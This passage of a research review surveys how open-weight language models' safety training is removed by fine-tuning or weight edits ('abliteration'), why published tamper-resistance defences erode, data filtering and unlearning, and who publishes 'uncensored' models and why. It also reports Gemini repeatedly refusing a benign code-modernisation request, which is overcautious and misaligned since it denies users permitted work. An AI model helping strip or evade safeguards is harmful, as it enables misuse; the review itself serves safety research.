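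Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences built in. Of these defences, TAR lowered the highest harmfulness score the most, by 0.12. But the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, compared with about 0.45 for the unprotected model. Some of that drop came from failing to answer in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers. The drop was much larger than the one Tamirisa and colleagues had measured on their own, easier test.

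Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models, using the settings recommended by the original papers. None withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's ability, and most barely changed how harmful the models were, on average, after malicious tampering. They cite Casper and colleagues, who observed that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, whereas in other teams' tests the best defences resisted several hundred.

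The defences did better against a weaker attack. The researchers limited one attack to 64 steps and made only 2 percent of its data harmful, then tuned two defences specifically against it. Booster lowered the harmfulness score of a retrained Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but lowered that of the base version of Llama-3-8B only from 0.56 to 0.41. A version of TAR lowered the score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. After the full-strength attack, the same tuned models all scored 0.82 or higher.

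*TamperBench* mostly covers changes to the weights, but *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found that some safeguards built to resist fine-tuning offer little protection against changes made without training.

### Why defences erode

Any test of whether a safeguard resists retraining has to end at some point, but a person who holds the weights can keep training for as long as they choose. Zloczower and colleagues base their criticism of the whole field on this difference.

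The developer acts once, before release, and has to build the defence around a limited guess about the modifier. In Akrich's terms, each defence has a projected modifier built into it. The developer may assume that retraining will move the weights only a short distance, that it will resemble a brief simulated attack, that harmful answers will depend on the same internal features as before, or that learning to give them will go on damaging other abilities. Nothing guarantees that these assumptions will hold after release. Each update changes the weights, and enough updates can take the model outside the conditions the developer prepared for. Simulating longer attacks doesn't solve this, because the modifier sees the finished model first and can then choose a longer run.

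This argument gives a good reason to expect erosion, but it doesn't prove that every defence must fail, or show when. A model could in principle move far from its released state and still be hard to make both harmful and capable. So Zloczower and colleagues tested the prediction, using six defences on four models with seven or eight billion weights. They trained each protected model at three learning rates, for 72 runs in total. Each run made three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, taking 3,375 steps, and they measured harmfulness and ability at 21 points in each.

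All 72 protected models were more harmful after retraining than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six protected versions finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected one finished at 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness began to rise during the first pass through the data, over about the same stretch of training as in the unprotected model. With Vaccine on Llama-2, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 while the model's ability improved.

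The results varied. A defence called VAA kept the harmfulness score of Zephyr, one of the four models, below 0.07 throughout. But the protected Zephyr was much less capable from the start, scoring 0.425 on a set of general questions, compared with 0.664 for the original. With the same defence, Qwen3's harmfulness rose to 0.363, then fell to 0.241 as the model's ability collapsed, so more training doesn't always give an attacker a better result.

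Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination once, on a single dataset, and didn't test RepNoise, TAR or SpecDef. Even their longest run had a limited budget, and they say they can't tell whether VAA would hold on Zephyr beyond it. Still, the rise in every run is hard to dismiss as chance, especially since they didn't tailor the attack to any defence.

### Scoring resistance over time

If resistance fades during training, a comparison of the model before and after will miss a good deal. One model may keep its safeguard for 400 steps and another lose it after 50, yet both may look the same at step 500. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, proposed a measure that takes account of the time in between. At each point $t$ in the retraining, they multiply safety by capability, then add up the results over all $T$ steps:

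$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\cdot\text{Capability}(t)\;dt$$

TRI stands for *tamper resistance integral*. Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average score on three general tests. TRI multiplies the two, so a model must be both safe and capable to score high. Dahlgren and Muhamed measured both every 100 steps up to step 500. Their published scores are all below 1, which implies that they divided the total by the number of steps to get an average.

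Suppose three models each start with a safety score of 0.70 and a capability score of 0.60, which multiply to a combined score of 0.42. Model A keeps its safeguard for 200 steps of retraining, then loses it gradually. Model B loses its safeguard within the first 100 steps. Model C's safety score rises to 0.90, but its capability score falls to 0.15.

| Step | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
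| 0 | 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 | 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 | 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 | 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 | 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.135 |
| 200 | 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 | 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 | 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.135 |
| 300 | 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 | 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 | 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.135 |
| 400 | 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 | 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 | 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.135 |
| 500 | 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 | 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 | 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.135 |
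| Average over the run | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

The average is the area under the straight lines joining the measurements, divided by 500. For model A, this is (0.21 + 0.42 + 0.42 + 0.36 + 0.24 + 0.12) ÷ 5 = 0.354, with the first and last values counted at half weight. Models A and B end in the same state, but A scores higher because it resisted retraining for longer. Model C scores lowest despite having the best safety figures.

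TAR had model C's problem. It came last among the eleven real models Dahlgren and Muhamed tested, with a score of 0.145 (0.161 in their text). Its average safety was 0.917 and its average capability was 0.144. A safety of 0.917 means it answered only about 8 percent of the questions correctly, far fewer than it would have by guessing. It presumably often failed to give a usable answer, so some of its apparent safety is probably malfunction.

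The top score, 0.358, went to Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini, which has no special defence against tampering. This points to a weakness in the measure, because a model that had little knowledge of biology to begin with gets a good safety score without resisting tampering. Small differences also mean little, because each test used only 100 questions. A Llama model with a defence called latent adversarial training practically tied with an undefended Llama 3.1, scoring 0.321 to its 0.316.

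### What a higher cost can achieve

No developer can promise that a safeguard will outlast every attempt to remove it, because anyone who has the weights can train for longer, change the method, or start again from the original file after a failure. Even a perfect safeguard could not stop an attacker with the budget to build a comparable model without one, and a rational attacker will do that once removing the safeguard costs as much. Tamirisa and colleagues and Rosati and colleagues both exclude people with that kind of budget from their claims.

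People who work on these defences reply that they don't need a promise of this kind, since a safeguard that makes retraining harder is enough for many threats. Rosati and colleagues distinguish between *safety*, where nobody is trying to defeat the safeguard, and *security*, where somebody is. They consider slower training useful for safety because it makes accidental loss of refusals less likely. For security, they expect it to deter people with little skill or money, but not a state that wants weapons. Tamirisa and colleagues add that developers have a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and may be failing in it if anybody can easily turn their model to dangerous uses.

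The reply's strength depends on how much cost a defence adds, and so far the amounts look tiny. The essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on a fairly small model cost about $200, or two cents a step. At that price, the 66 to 126 steps that undid TAR in Rosati and colleagues' comparison would cost between one and three dollars. The forty attempts that Hossain and colleagues allowed for each combination would cost roughly a hundred dollars at most. These figures are rough because the price per step varies with the model and the equipment, and they leave out the time and knowledge needed to run the attempts. Steps also cost far more on the largest models. But the essay points out that nobody has rigorously studied whether larger models take more or fewer steps, so it is unclear whether the defences would add much cost there.

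The cost argument works better for accidental weakening of a model's refusals than for deliberate removal. Companies that weaken the refusals by accident each do so in their own retraining, so a defence built into the original model can help all of them. People who want the refusals gone can share a single altered copy, so only the first of them has to pay for removal, however much that costs.

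## Does leaving knowledge out work better than teaching refusal?

Filtering the pretraining data keeps a model from acquiring an ability, whereas refusal training leaves the ability in place and teaches the model to refuse requests to use it. Refusal training is like a seat-belt interlock, which stops a working car from starting until the driver buckles up, and filtering is like removing the engine. In Akrich's terms, both are inscriptions, but only the refusal is a prescription, because the filter gives the user nothing to obey or evade.

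Someone who retrains a model to undo refusal training only has to reconnect an ability that is already in the weights. If the knowledge was filtered out instead, they have to find suitable texts and train the model on them until it has learned their contents. Experiments mostly confirm that this is more work, at least for scientific knowledge, though it still takes little computing. Filtering doesn't help with many norms about how people treat each other, because there is nothing to filter out.

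### Training without the dangerous texts

The main evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several language models from scratch, some with texts related to biological threats and some without. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and processed 550 billion tokens, mostly web text, with more scientific papers and instructions in the final stage.

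Nobody could read the roughly 400 million web documents, so the researchers built a filter with two stages:

1. A language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 papers on sensitive biology, which produced a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Nearly 92 percent of the web documents contained too few of these terms to need further review.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the flagged documents and decided which ones to discard.

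Running both filtering stages throughout took less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training. The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and discarded everything the blocklist flagged, between 8 and 9.5 percent of documents. The "weak" filter added the classifier only in the final stage of training, which cut the share discarded there to about 5 percent. In a test, the blocklist caught 98 percent of the sensitive documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless.

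The researchers measured the effect with the WMDP biology questions, but found that a model could score 46 percent by always choosing the longest answer. So they removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare them. Guessing would score 25 percent on either version.

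| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers rated separately | General ability (four tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering therefore removed much of the measured knowledge and had almost no effect on general ability. But the unfiltered model didn't know much biology either, so these results can't show how well a filter would work on a model that knew more.

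O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had kept out. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, which the researchers describe as more than ten times better than existing safeguards added after pretraining. They compared filtering directly with *circuit breaking*, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity on harmful text. Before any retraining, circuit breaking had worked about as well as filtering, and slightly better on multiple-choice questions. (They left out TAR because they considered it expensive and delicate.)

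The researchers also retrained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' biology scores didn't change. This result may matter more to most people who adapt open-weight models. A company building a customer service assistant can accidentally remove a model's refusals, but it is unlikely to teach the model virology.

### Is it the missing knowledge?

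In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) doubt that the missing knowledge explains the resistance. Rosati had also worked on SpecDef, which slows retraining by rescaling a model's weights without changing its answers. The new study rescaled the *Deep Ignorance* models in a similar way, both to speed up retraining and to slow it down. After one rescaling, the strongly filtered model learned a set of biology questions about as quickly as the unfiltered one, reaching 69.3 percent accuracy after 293 updates, compared with 68.9 percent for the unfiltered model. After another, the unfiltered model learned more slowly than the filtered one.

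The researchers conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance of its own, which goes further than their results. Their runs were very short compared with 10,000 steps. On questions held back from training, the rescaled filtered model scored 54.0 percent and the ordinary unfiltered one 60.0 percent. We would expect a gap in that direction if knowledge mattered, but with only three runs of each model, it could be chance. Their stronger evidence is a mathematical proof that a model's ignorance of a subject can't by itself guarantee that the model will learn it slowly.

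### Why unlearning is weaker

Unlearning is meant to achieve the same result without the expense of a new pretraining run. The runs for *Deep Ignorance* used a computing contract worth $476,000. The usual methods scramble a finished model's internal activity on hazardous text, as the first stage of TAR does.

This disturbance can leave the knowledge in the weights. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) attributes the problem partly to neurons that learn to suppress the knowledge without removing it. Retraining can undo the suppression, and the knowledge then reappears, including parts that weren't in the retraining data. Retraining on unrelated, harmless data can also bring it back. Qi and colleagues found this with TAR, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) confirms it for unlearning more generally. An unlearned model is therefore often more like a car with an interlock than a car with no engine.

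Direct comparisons mostly favour filtering, by varying amounts. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. They measured how much retraining on medical papers a model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. At the largest size, a model trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens as one put through unlearning, and a model trained with a finer filter needed 13 times as many.

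The finer filter works on single tokens, because documents about other subjects often contain a little medical content. For example, an article on hydroponic farming may mention *E. coli* in one sentence. A document filter must keep or discard the whole article, but a token filter can replace just the medical words with a placeholder. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. The token filter slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology, but not of more distant subjects.

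### Removable parts

Every filter depends on labels, and some labels will be wrong. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the harm from these errors by collecting the unwanted knowledge in a small set of reserved weights. Text labelled as unwanted can change only those weights, and the model has to predict text labelled as safe with them switched off. Unlabelled text can change any weight, but unwanted material in it tends to change the reserved ones. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

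The researchers tried this on a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. Restoring the lost biology took 92 million tokens of retraining, compared with 13 million after unlearning. It also took 92 million after strict filtering, so the method was no more resistant to retraining than a good filter. The model did keep more of its other knowledge for the same loss of biology, but it needed about 6 percent more computation to learn that other knowledge.

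Building a model from separable parts also lets a developer produce two versions from one training run. Trusted users could get the complete model, and everyone else could get the version without the sensitive part. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) develops this idea.

Both methods require the developer to plan for removal before pretraining. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead start from a finished model. The model must have a *mixture-of-experts* design, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. They add new experts, train the model to send hazardous material to them, and then remove those experts. On one recent model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, this lowered the WMDP biology score by 48.4 points and changed the score on a test of general knowledge by less than 3 points.

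After 250 million tokens of ordinary further training, the score rose only from 32.4 to 42.8 percent. With the best competing unlearning method, the same training raised it from 44.1 to 78.3 percent, close to the original model's 83.2. This looks like a solution for models that already exist, though the test was mild. The training data were ordinary, and in the full procedure the developer does this training with the new experts still attached, then removes them. The result is therefore better evidence about a developer's own later training than about what somebody could do with the public version.

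Developers can also train a model to be bad at a subject while it learns everything else. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents for one step in the opposite direction, which made the model worse at predicting them. The resulting model, with about one billion weights, needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million for a model that had only been through filtering.

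The same study's results for filtering itself are less encouraging. Adding unlearning to the filtered model raised the figure only to 0.15 million tokens, so neither method was much of an obstacle. Even the 2.09 million tokens are about a hundredth of one percent of what the model saw in pretraining. Token counts from different studies aren't comparable, though. A small model may catch up on predicting medical papers largely by learning how such papers are written, which is easier than learning enough to pass a test.

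### What a filter can't leave out

A model can use a fact it hasn't learned if somebody supplies it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and tested their models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made it harder for them to use the text, but no combination of safeguards withstood retraining and supplied text together.

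This weakness may matter less than it seems, because a person who can find the right passage can also read it. The model still helps if the passage is hard to understand or the relevant facts are scattered over many papers. O'Brien and colleagues see an advantage in this weakness for hosted models, where a provider could keep dual-use knowledge in a separate library and open it only to trusted users.

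Filtering is also hard when good and bad uses require the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering has worked best when developers removed an entire field of science or engineering, and less well for niche topics. They say it's an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security, since defenders have to understand attacks. They also cite a filter applied to gpt-oss that was ineffective, and note that developers rarely publish enough detail to explain why results differ.

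A broad filter affects everyone, including the vaccine researcher who needs the missing virology. If a model refuses, this researcher at least knows that the developer has set a limit, whereas a filtered model may just give a poor answer. *Position* (2026), which examines how others could misuse alignment methods, points out that data filtering can also suppress information a government or company doesn't want people to have. Users would have no refusal to notice or complain about, and an analyst would have very little to de-scribe, in Akrich's terms.

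However, developers can also train a filtered model to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions but answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal declined held-out medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without declining more ordinary questions. The researchers suggest this was because it only had to distinguish familiar material from unfamiliar. It had more trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would struggle to make it refuse one and discuss the other.

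Many norms prohibit conduct that requires no special knowledge, so a developer can't prevent it by leaving knowledge out without also removing abilities that ordinary uses need. A message that harasses someone uses the same words and grammar as other messages, and a model that can write a convincing letter from a bank can write a fraudulent one. When a sexual image of a real person is abusive, the reason is usually that the person didn't agree to it, and a training image doesn't show whether anyone agreed. The developer of an image model could leave out all sexual images, but that would enforce a much broader norm than the one against abuse.

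O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which models trained on less toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour, even after safety training. When they tested some of these models, they found that filtering did not consistently make them harder to retrain for harm. They suspect that a propensity, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime, doesn't depend on precise information and can arise from almost any text. Detailed scientific knowledge, by contrast, comes from a small share of documents, which a developer can remove. To control conduct, developers still have to rely mostly on refusal training and on controls outside the model.

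### A moving target

Even where filtering works, some people who study biological risk doubt that it will keep working. They argue that tamper resistance weakens over time because the computing needed to defeat a safeguard gets cheaper every year. The calculation starts from the $200 estimate for 10,000 steps, the length of the longest runs in *Deep Ignorance*. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate a lower cost, about $50 for a single run.

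Suppose a safeguard should still cost an attacker at least $10,000 to defeat three years from now. If the same money buys 1.4 times as much computing power each year, the safeguard must cost about $27,000 to defeat today. If better training methods raise the combined improvement to 4.2 times a year, it must cost about $740,000.

Larger models could make up some of the difference, because they cost more to retrain. The argument assumes that the cost follows a simple rule:

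$$C = C_0\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{k}$$

- $C$ is the cost of defeating the safeguard in a model with $N$ weights.
- $C_0$ is the known cost for a model with $N_0$ weights, here $200 for 7 billion.
- $k$ measures how quickly the cost rises with size. If $k$ is 1, a model ten times as large costs ten times as much.

The rule then gives the smallest $k$ that would keep the cost above $10,000 for three years.

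| Size of model | $k$ needed, cheaper hardware only | $k$ needed, better training methods too |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 700 billion weights | 1.1 | 1.8 |

Two studies published after this argument allow rough estimates of $k$. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that process protein sequences instead of text. Restoring the lost performance took 0.29 to 0.44 units of computation for a model with 150 million weights and 14 to 24 units for one with 3 billion, which implies a $k$ of about 1.2 to 1.5. But the rise was slower between the two largest sizes, and restoring even the largest model cost less than $80. Glarou and Jaggi's figures imply a $k$ of about 0.9 for filtering alone and 1.8 for filtering with suppression.

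If these values held for much larger models, plain filtering might meet the easiest requirement in the table, and suppression might barely meet the requirement of 1.8 for a very large model. But the results come from models with at most 3 billion weights, and this extrapolates them to models more than two hundred times larger. The two studies also disagree about filtering. The estimates therefore mainly show that these methods can't yet be ruled out.

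The faster rate of decline probably overstates the problem for any particular model. Better training methods mainly reduce the cost of building a new model of a given ability. Someone who retrains a released model has to work with its existing size and design, so the hardware trend is a better guide. But filtering one model gives little protection if another developer publishes an equally capable open-weight model without filtering, because that person can use the newer model instead.

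Data may also cost more than computing. O'Brien and colleagues concede that a person who can run 100 steps of retraining can almost certainly run thousands, and they expect good data to be the greater obstacle. The WMDP datasets and questions are only a fairly harmless proxy for hazardous knowledge, yet they cost more than $200,000 to make, and cheaper chips don't directly lower that cost. For protein models, however, most of the relevant data are already public, so Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to sensitive data or to the models themselves.

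The cost of training a comparable model without the safeguard limits how much any safeguard can add, and that cost is falling too. Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences with 40 billion weights, cost an estimated $10 million to train. At the faster rate of decline, the cost of training such a model would fall below $100,000 in about four years; with hardware progress alone, it would take more than a decade. Falling costs are therefore a good reason to treat filtering as a way to gain time for other defences. They don't affect its other benefit, which is that ordinary retraining is unlikely to undo the filtering by accident.

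### From answers to laboratory work

These costs are for restoring a model's performance on tests, which doesn't show whether better answers would help anyone do dangerous laboratory work. To study that, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models, with the providers' safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

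The main measure was how many participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Four of 77 people with AI models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of 76 without them (6.6 percent), a difference well within chance. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent compared with 55.3 percent), but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

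The trial does not rule out that the models helped. The researchers had expected far more people to finish, and with so few successes they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks combined, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI models also got further through most of the procedures.

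The result is even weaker evidence about current models. Participants began with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised systems already make fewer such mistakes. They warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. Better models may help less with manual skills, which novices need to see demonstrated. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

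## Why do users change released models, and whose norms do they undo?

Hugging Face, the website where most developers of open-weight models publish them, hosts thousands of altered versions that their makers advertise as "uncensored". Another common label is "abliterated", which refers to a way of editing a model's weights directly so that it stops refusing requests. Researchers have used these labels to estimate how many altered models exist, but it is much harder to find out what people do with them.

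### Counting altered models

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for labels of this kind and found 8,608 repositories that 1,303 accounts had published by September 2025. Each repository usually held one model, and the total was fewer than one in 200 of the models on the site. In a newer count, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs found 3,471 original altered models from January 2024 to early March 2026, and 8,164 copies made by other people, most of them compressed to run on ordinary computers.

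Other totals count different sets of models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models, including some that had never had refusal training. One of these, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1, had more than 19 million downloads, and nobody had removed a norm from it. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024.

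The label is usually accurate, at least for prominent models. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models, which complied fully or partly with 80.0 percent on average, compared with 19.2 percent for five unaltered models. He favoured large and recent models from each family, so the average may not describe the typical upload. Some of his search terms, such as "roleplay", could also have matched models whose makers had not changed the refusals.

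The 8,608 repositories had 43.1 million recorded downloads, and repositories published by five accounts received 60.6 percent of them. One popular unaltered model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. We can't tell how many people these downloads represent, because Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per user and a rented server may fetch the same model every time it starts.

According to 10a Labs, makers went from publishing about 89 original altered models a month to about 338 after a free tool began to automate the removal of refusals in November 2025. Much of this increase probably came from the work becoming easier. Demand seems to have been growing already, since the number of new applications built on altered models had started to climb in mid-2025. 10a Labs links that rise to software that made the models easier to install.

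At least 1,055 accounts had published originals by March 2026. Most people who use an altered model have presumably never altered one, and their reasons may differ from those of the people who do. For example, a programmer might alter a model because they enjoy the technical problem, and someone else might download it to get help with a novel.

### Reasons that people give

Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) examined users' reasons in the most detail in *Open AI in the Wild*. They analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments written between March 2023 and January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines.

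Many of the reasons for choosing an open-weight model were unrelated to refusals. Some members had seen a provider change a hosted model without notice and break their work. One used models in therapy and needed to keep patients' information private. Another calculated that processing eight billion tokens cost $20 in electricity at home and $400 from the cheapest online provider.

Other members did object to refusals. They called the filters on commercial models "paternalistic", and compared a model limited for safety to "a dull knife that can't cut". They used uncensored versions to write horror stories and for erotic role-play, which some defended as a safer alternative to conventional pornography. Lee and colleagues did not count how common each theme was, and they drew on the most discussed threads on an enthusiast forum, so their study shows that these motives exist but not how many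 of the people behind 43 million downloads share them.

Curiosity is better documented among people who *jailbreak* hosted chatbots, or word requests to get around a refusal. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), 14.2 percent of chatbot users said they had done this to explore the system's limits, 13.4 percent for entertainment, and 13.2 percent to get information it had refused them. Some gave more than one reason. In interviews for *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), people who attack language models also described curiosity, fun and a wish to discover risks as motives. But a jailbreak doesn't change the model's weights and lasts only as long as the conversation. People who alter a model, or look for an altered one, may want a more lasting change.

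Some work seems to need a model that doesn't refuse. Noam Schwartz, whose company Alice tests the safety of AI models, told NPR that altered models help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, said police could use them to simulate attacks. Safety researchers also remove refusals, as Wallace and colleagues did at OpenAI before the release of gpt-oss. These examples show that legitimate uses exist, but nobody has measured how common they are.

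A model may also refuse work that its developer never meant to forbid. The GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, asked an early version of Google's Gemini to modernise an eight-year-old database query. GDELT's *The Hidden Dangers Of Generative Coding (CodeGen) Guardrails* describes how Gemini repeatedly refused, apparently because the query concerned wildlife crime and listed news outlets' web addresses, which Gemini treated as personal information. In some attempts it rewrote the code but removed the central function. Gemini was a hosted model, so GDELT couldn't retrain it. Someone whose open-weight model refused in this way could retrain it, which would correct the developer's mistake more than reject the developer's norm.

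The evidence is weakest for local language and law as reasons to change a model. When members of r/LocalLLaMA listed what they wanted from the next version of Google's Gemma, they asked for better multilingual support and looser filters, but as separate requests. 10a Labs found altered models in well-known Chinese-language chat projects but did not establish why the developers had chosen them. The clearest example of removing refusals that follow one country's law comes from Perplexity, an American company.

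Other people object to the developer having this authority at all. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the tool released in late 2025, told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and that this creates a stifling intellectual climate. He also fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. More accurate refusals wouldn't answer either objection.

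Some people also sell altered models. Venice.ai, which offers access to many models, commissioned an altered version of a Mistral model from an established maker of uncensored models, and it charges for several uncensored products.

### What is known about harm

Some users intend harm. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums, where experienced members were guiding newcomers. The listings were mainly for erotic role-play, writing malicious code and hacking. NPR reported that a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research an attack on a building in the United States. It also reported that a cybercrime forum member who wanted help with scam calls was pointed to Weidmann's tool.

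The most quoted figure is that a quarter of applications built on altered models are malicious. 10a Labs used an AI model to sort 1,643 projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and classed 411 as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 as ambiguous. Nine of the projects were dedicated malware generators. Nobody checked the AI model's accuracy against human judgement. There also seems to have been no category for harmless applications, even though about a sixth of the projects process documents. The counts don't show how often people ran the code or whether they hurt anyone with it.

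The meaning of "malicious" varies too. Lin and colleagues treat sexual role-play and sexual storytelling as cybercriminal activities, alongside hacking and writing malicious code. Some of the role-play they found sexualises children, which hardly anyone would defend. But their category also includes adult erotic fiction, which members of r/LocalLLaMA defended as a use. A reader who accepts the fiction but rejects the hacking would count fewer of the listed applications as misuse than Lin and colleagues do.

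Better data may not come soon, because people can run altered models offline, where no provider sees their requests. The lack of a victim count is therefore weak evidence that these models are safe. It also isn't evidence that most of their users mean harm, and the motives researchers have recorded suggest that many don't.

### Who wrote the script?

Developers usually describe refusals as a matter of safety. In *Autocompleting inequality*, the sociologist Zajko (2025) examines them as a form of social ordering, a way of deciding how a model may speak about groups of people and which inequalities it will repeat. He studied documents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published about training their models, including instructions for the workers who rate replies.

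Those workers wrote part of the script, under supervision. Their instructions can't cover every case, so they have to guess what the company would want. Zajko draws on earlier research into outsourced data work, which found that workers learned that an "accurate" label meant the one their superiors preferred. OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that it had aligned an early model to its labellers' preferences, which its own instructions and payments had influenced.

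One of Zajko's examples shows how such training changes a social assumption. When asked who was getting married, an early version of GPT-4 told stories about "Lisa" and "Mark", following the usual pattern of its pretraining text. By the time of release, OpenAI had replaced this pattern with its own choice, training the model to ask for more context.

Zajko argues that such choices mainly protect the companies. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users got it to produce racist messages, and a similar scandal could have ended ChatGPT. Companies may also retreat from a norm that becomes controversial. When OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 3, it published before-and-after portraits of veterinarians to show that adjustments had made them more diverse in age and race. In February 2024, Google's image generator drew a backlash for depicting racially diverse Nazis, and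 Google stopped it from generating people for about half a year. That August, Zajko requested 40 portraits of veterinarians from OpenAI's system, and the results were as uniformly white as OpenAI's "before" examples. He says he can't tell whether OpenAI weakened the adjustment to avoid a similar controversy.

The commercial explanation fits these cases well, but it's harder to apply to every refusal. A refusal to help make a weapon protects the company's reputation and may also protect people who have never heard of the company. We can't tell from published documents which purpose came first. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, analyse these documents as a way for companies to establish their authority and legitimacy on safety.

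In *Generating the Language of AI Harms* (2026), Ciston applies critical code studies, which interprets software the way a critic interprets a text, to the guardrails of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta and OpenAI. Her analysis is a de-scription in Akrich's sense, and its material includes code examples, training data and the documentation of moderation tools that companies offer to other developers. She argues that guardrails are ideological as well as technical, because their categories define and limit some conversations and promote others.

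Categories of safety risk vary considerably between developers. *LLM Safety Overview* (2025), a tutorial at a computational linguistics conference, says of standard classifications that there are "No standard ones!" The tools built on these categories also disagree. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) ran three of them on 257,210 sentences that had passed all four of the pretraining data filters it tested. One tool flagged 3,921 sentences as unsafe and another flagged 10,800. The tools most often flagged sentences for issues of intellectual property, privacy and politics.

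Some categories are also hard to inspect. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) audits how moderation models treat reclaimed slurs, words that a group has taken over from people who used them as insults. The documentation for one of these models, WildGuard, lists 13 subcategories of harm but doesn't define the one for toxic language and hate speech. WildGuard also reports only that a message is harmful, without naming the category, so a member of the group whose message is flagged can't tell which rule applied. These tools are separate programs, so their categories show how differently developers define harm in writing, but don't directly show what refusal training has put into a model's weights.

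Removing refusals doesn't make a model neutral. Zajko notes that gender stereotypes are especially evident in models from before ChatGPT and in recent uncensored chatbots. The pretraining text also contains norms, although nobody deliberately chose them, and they become more visible when the later training is removed.

### R1 1776

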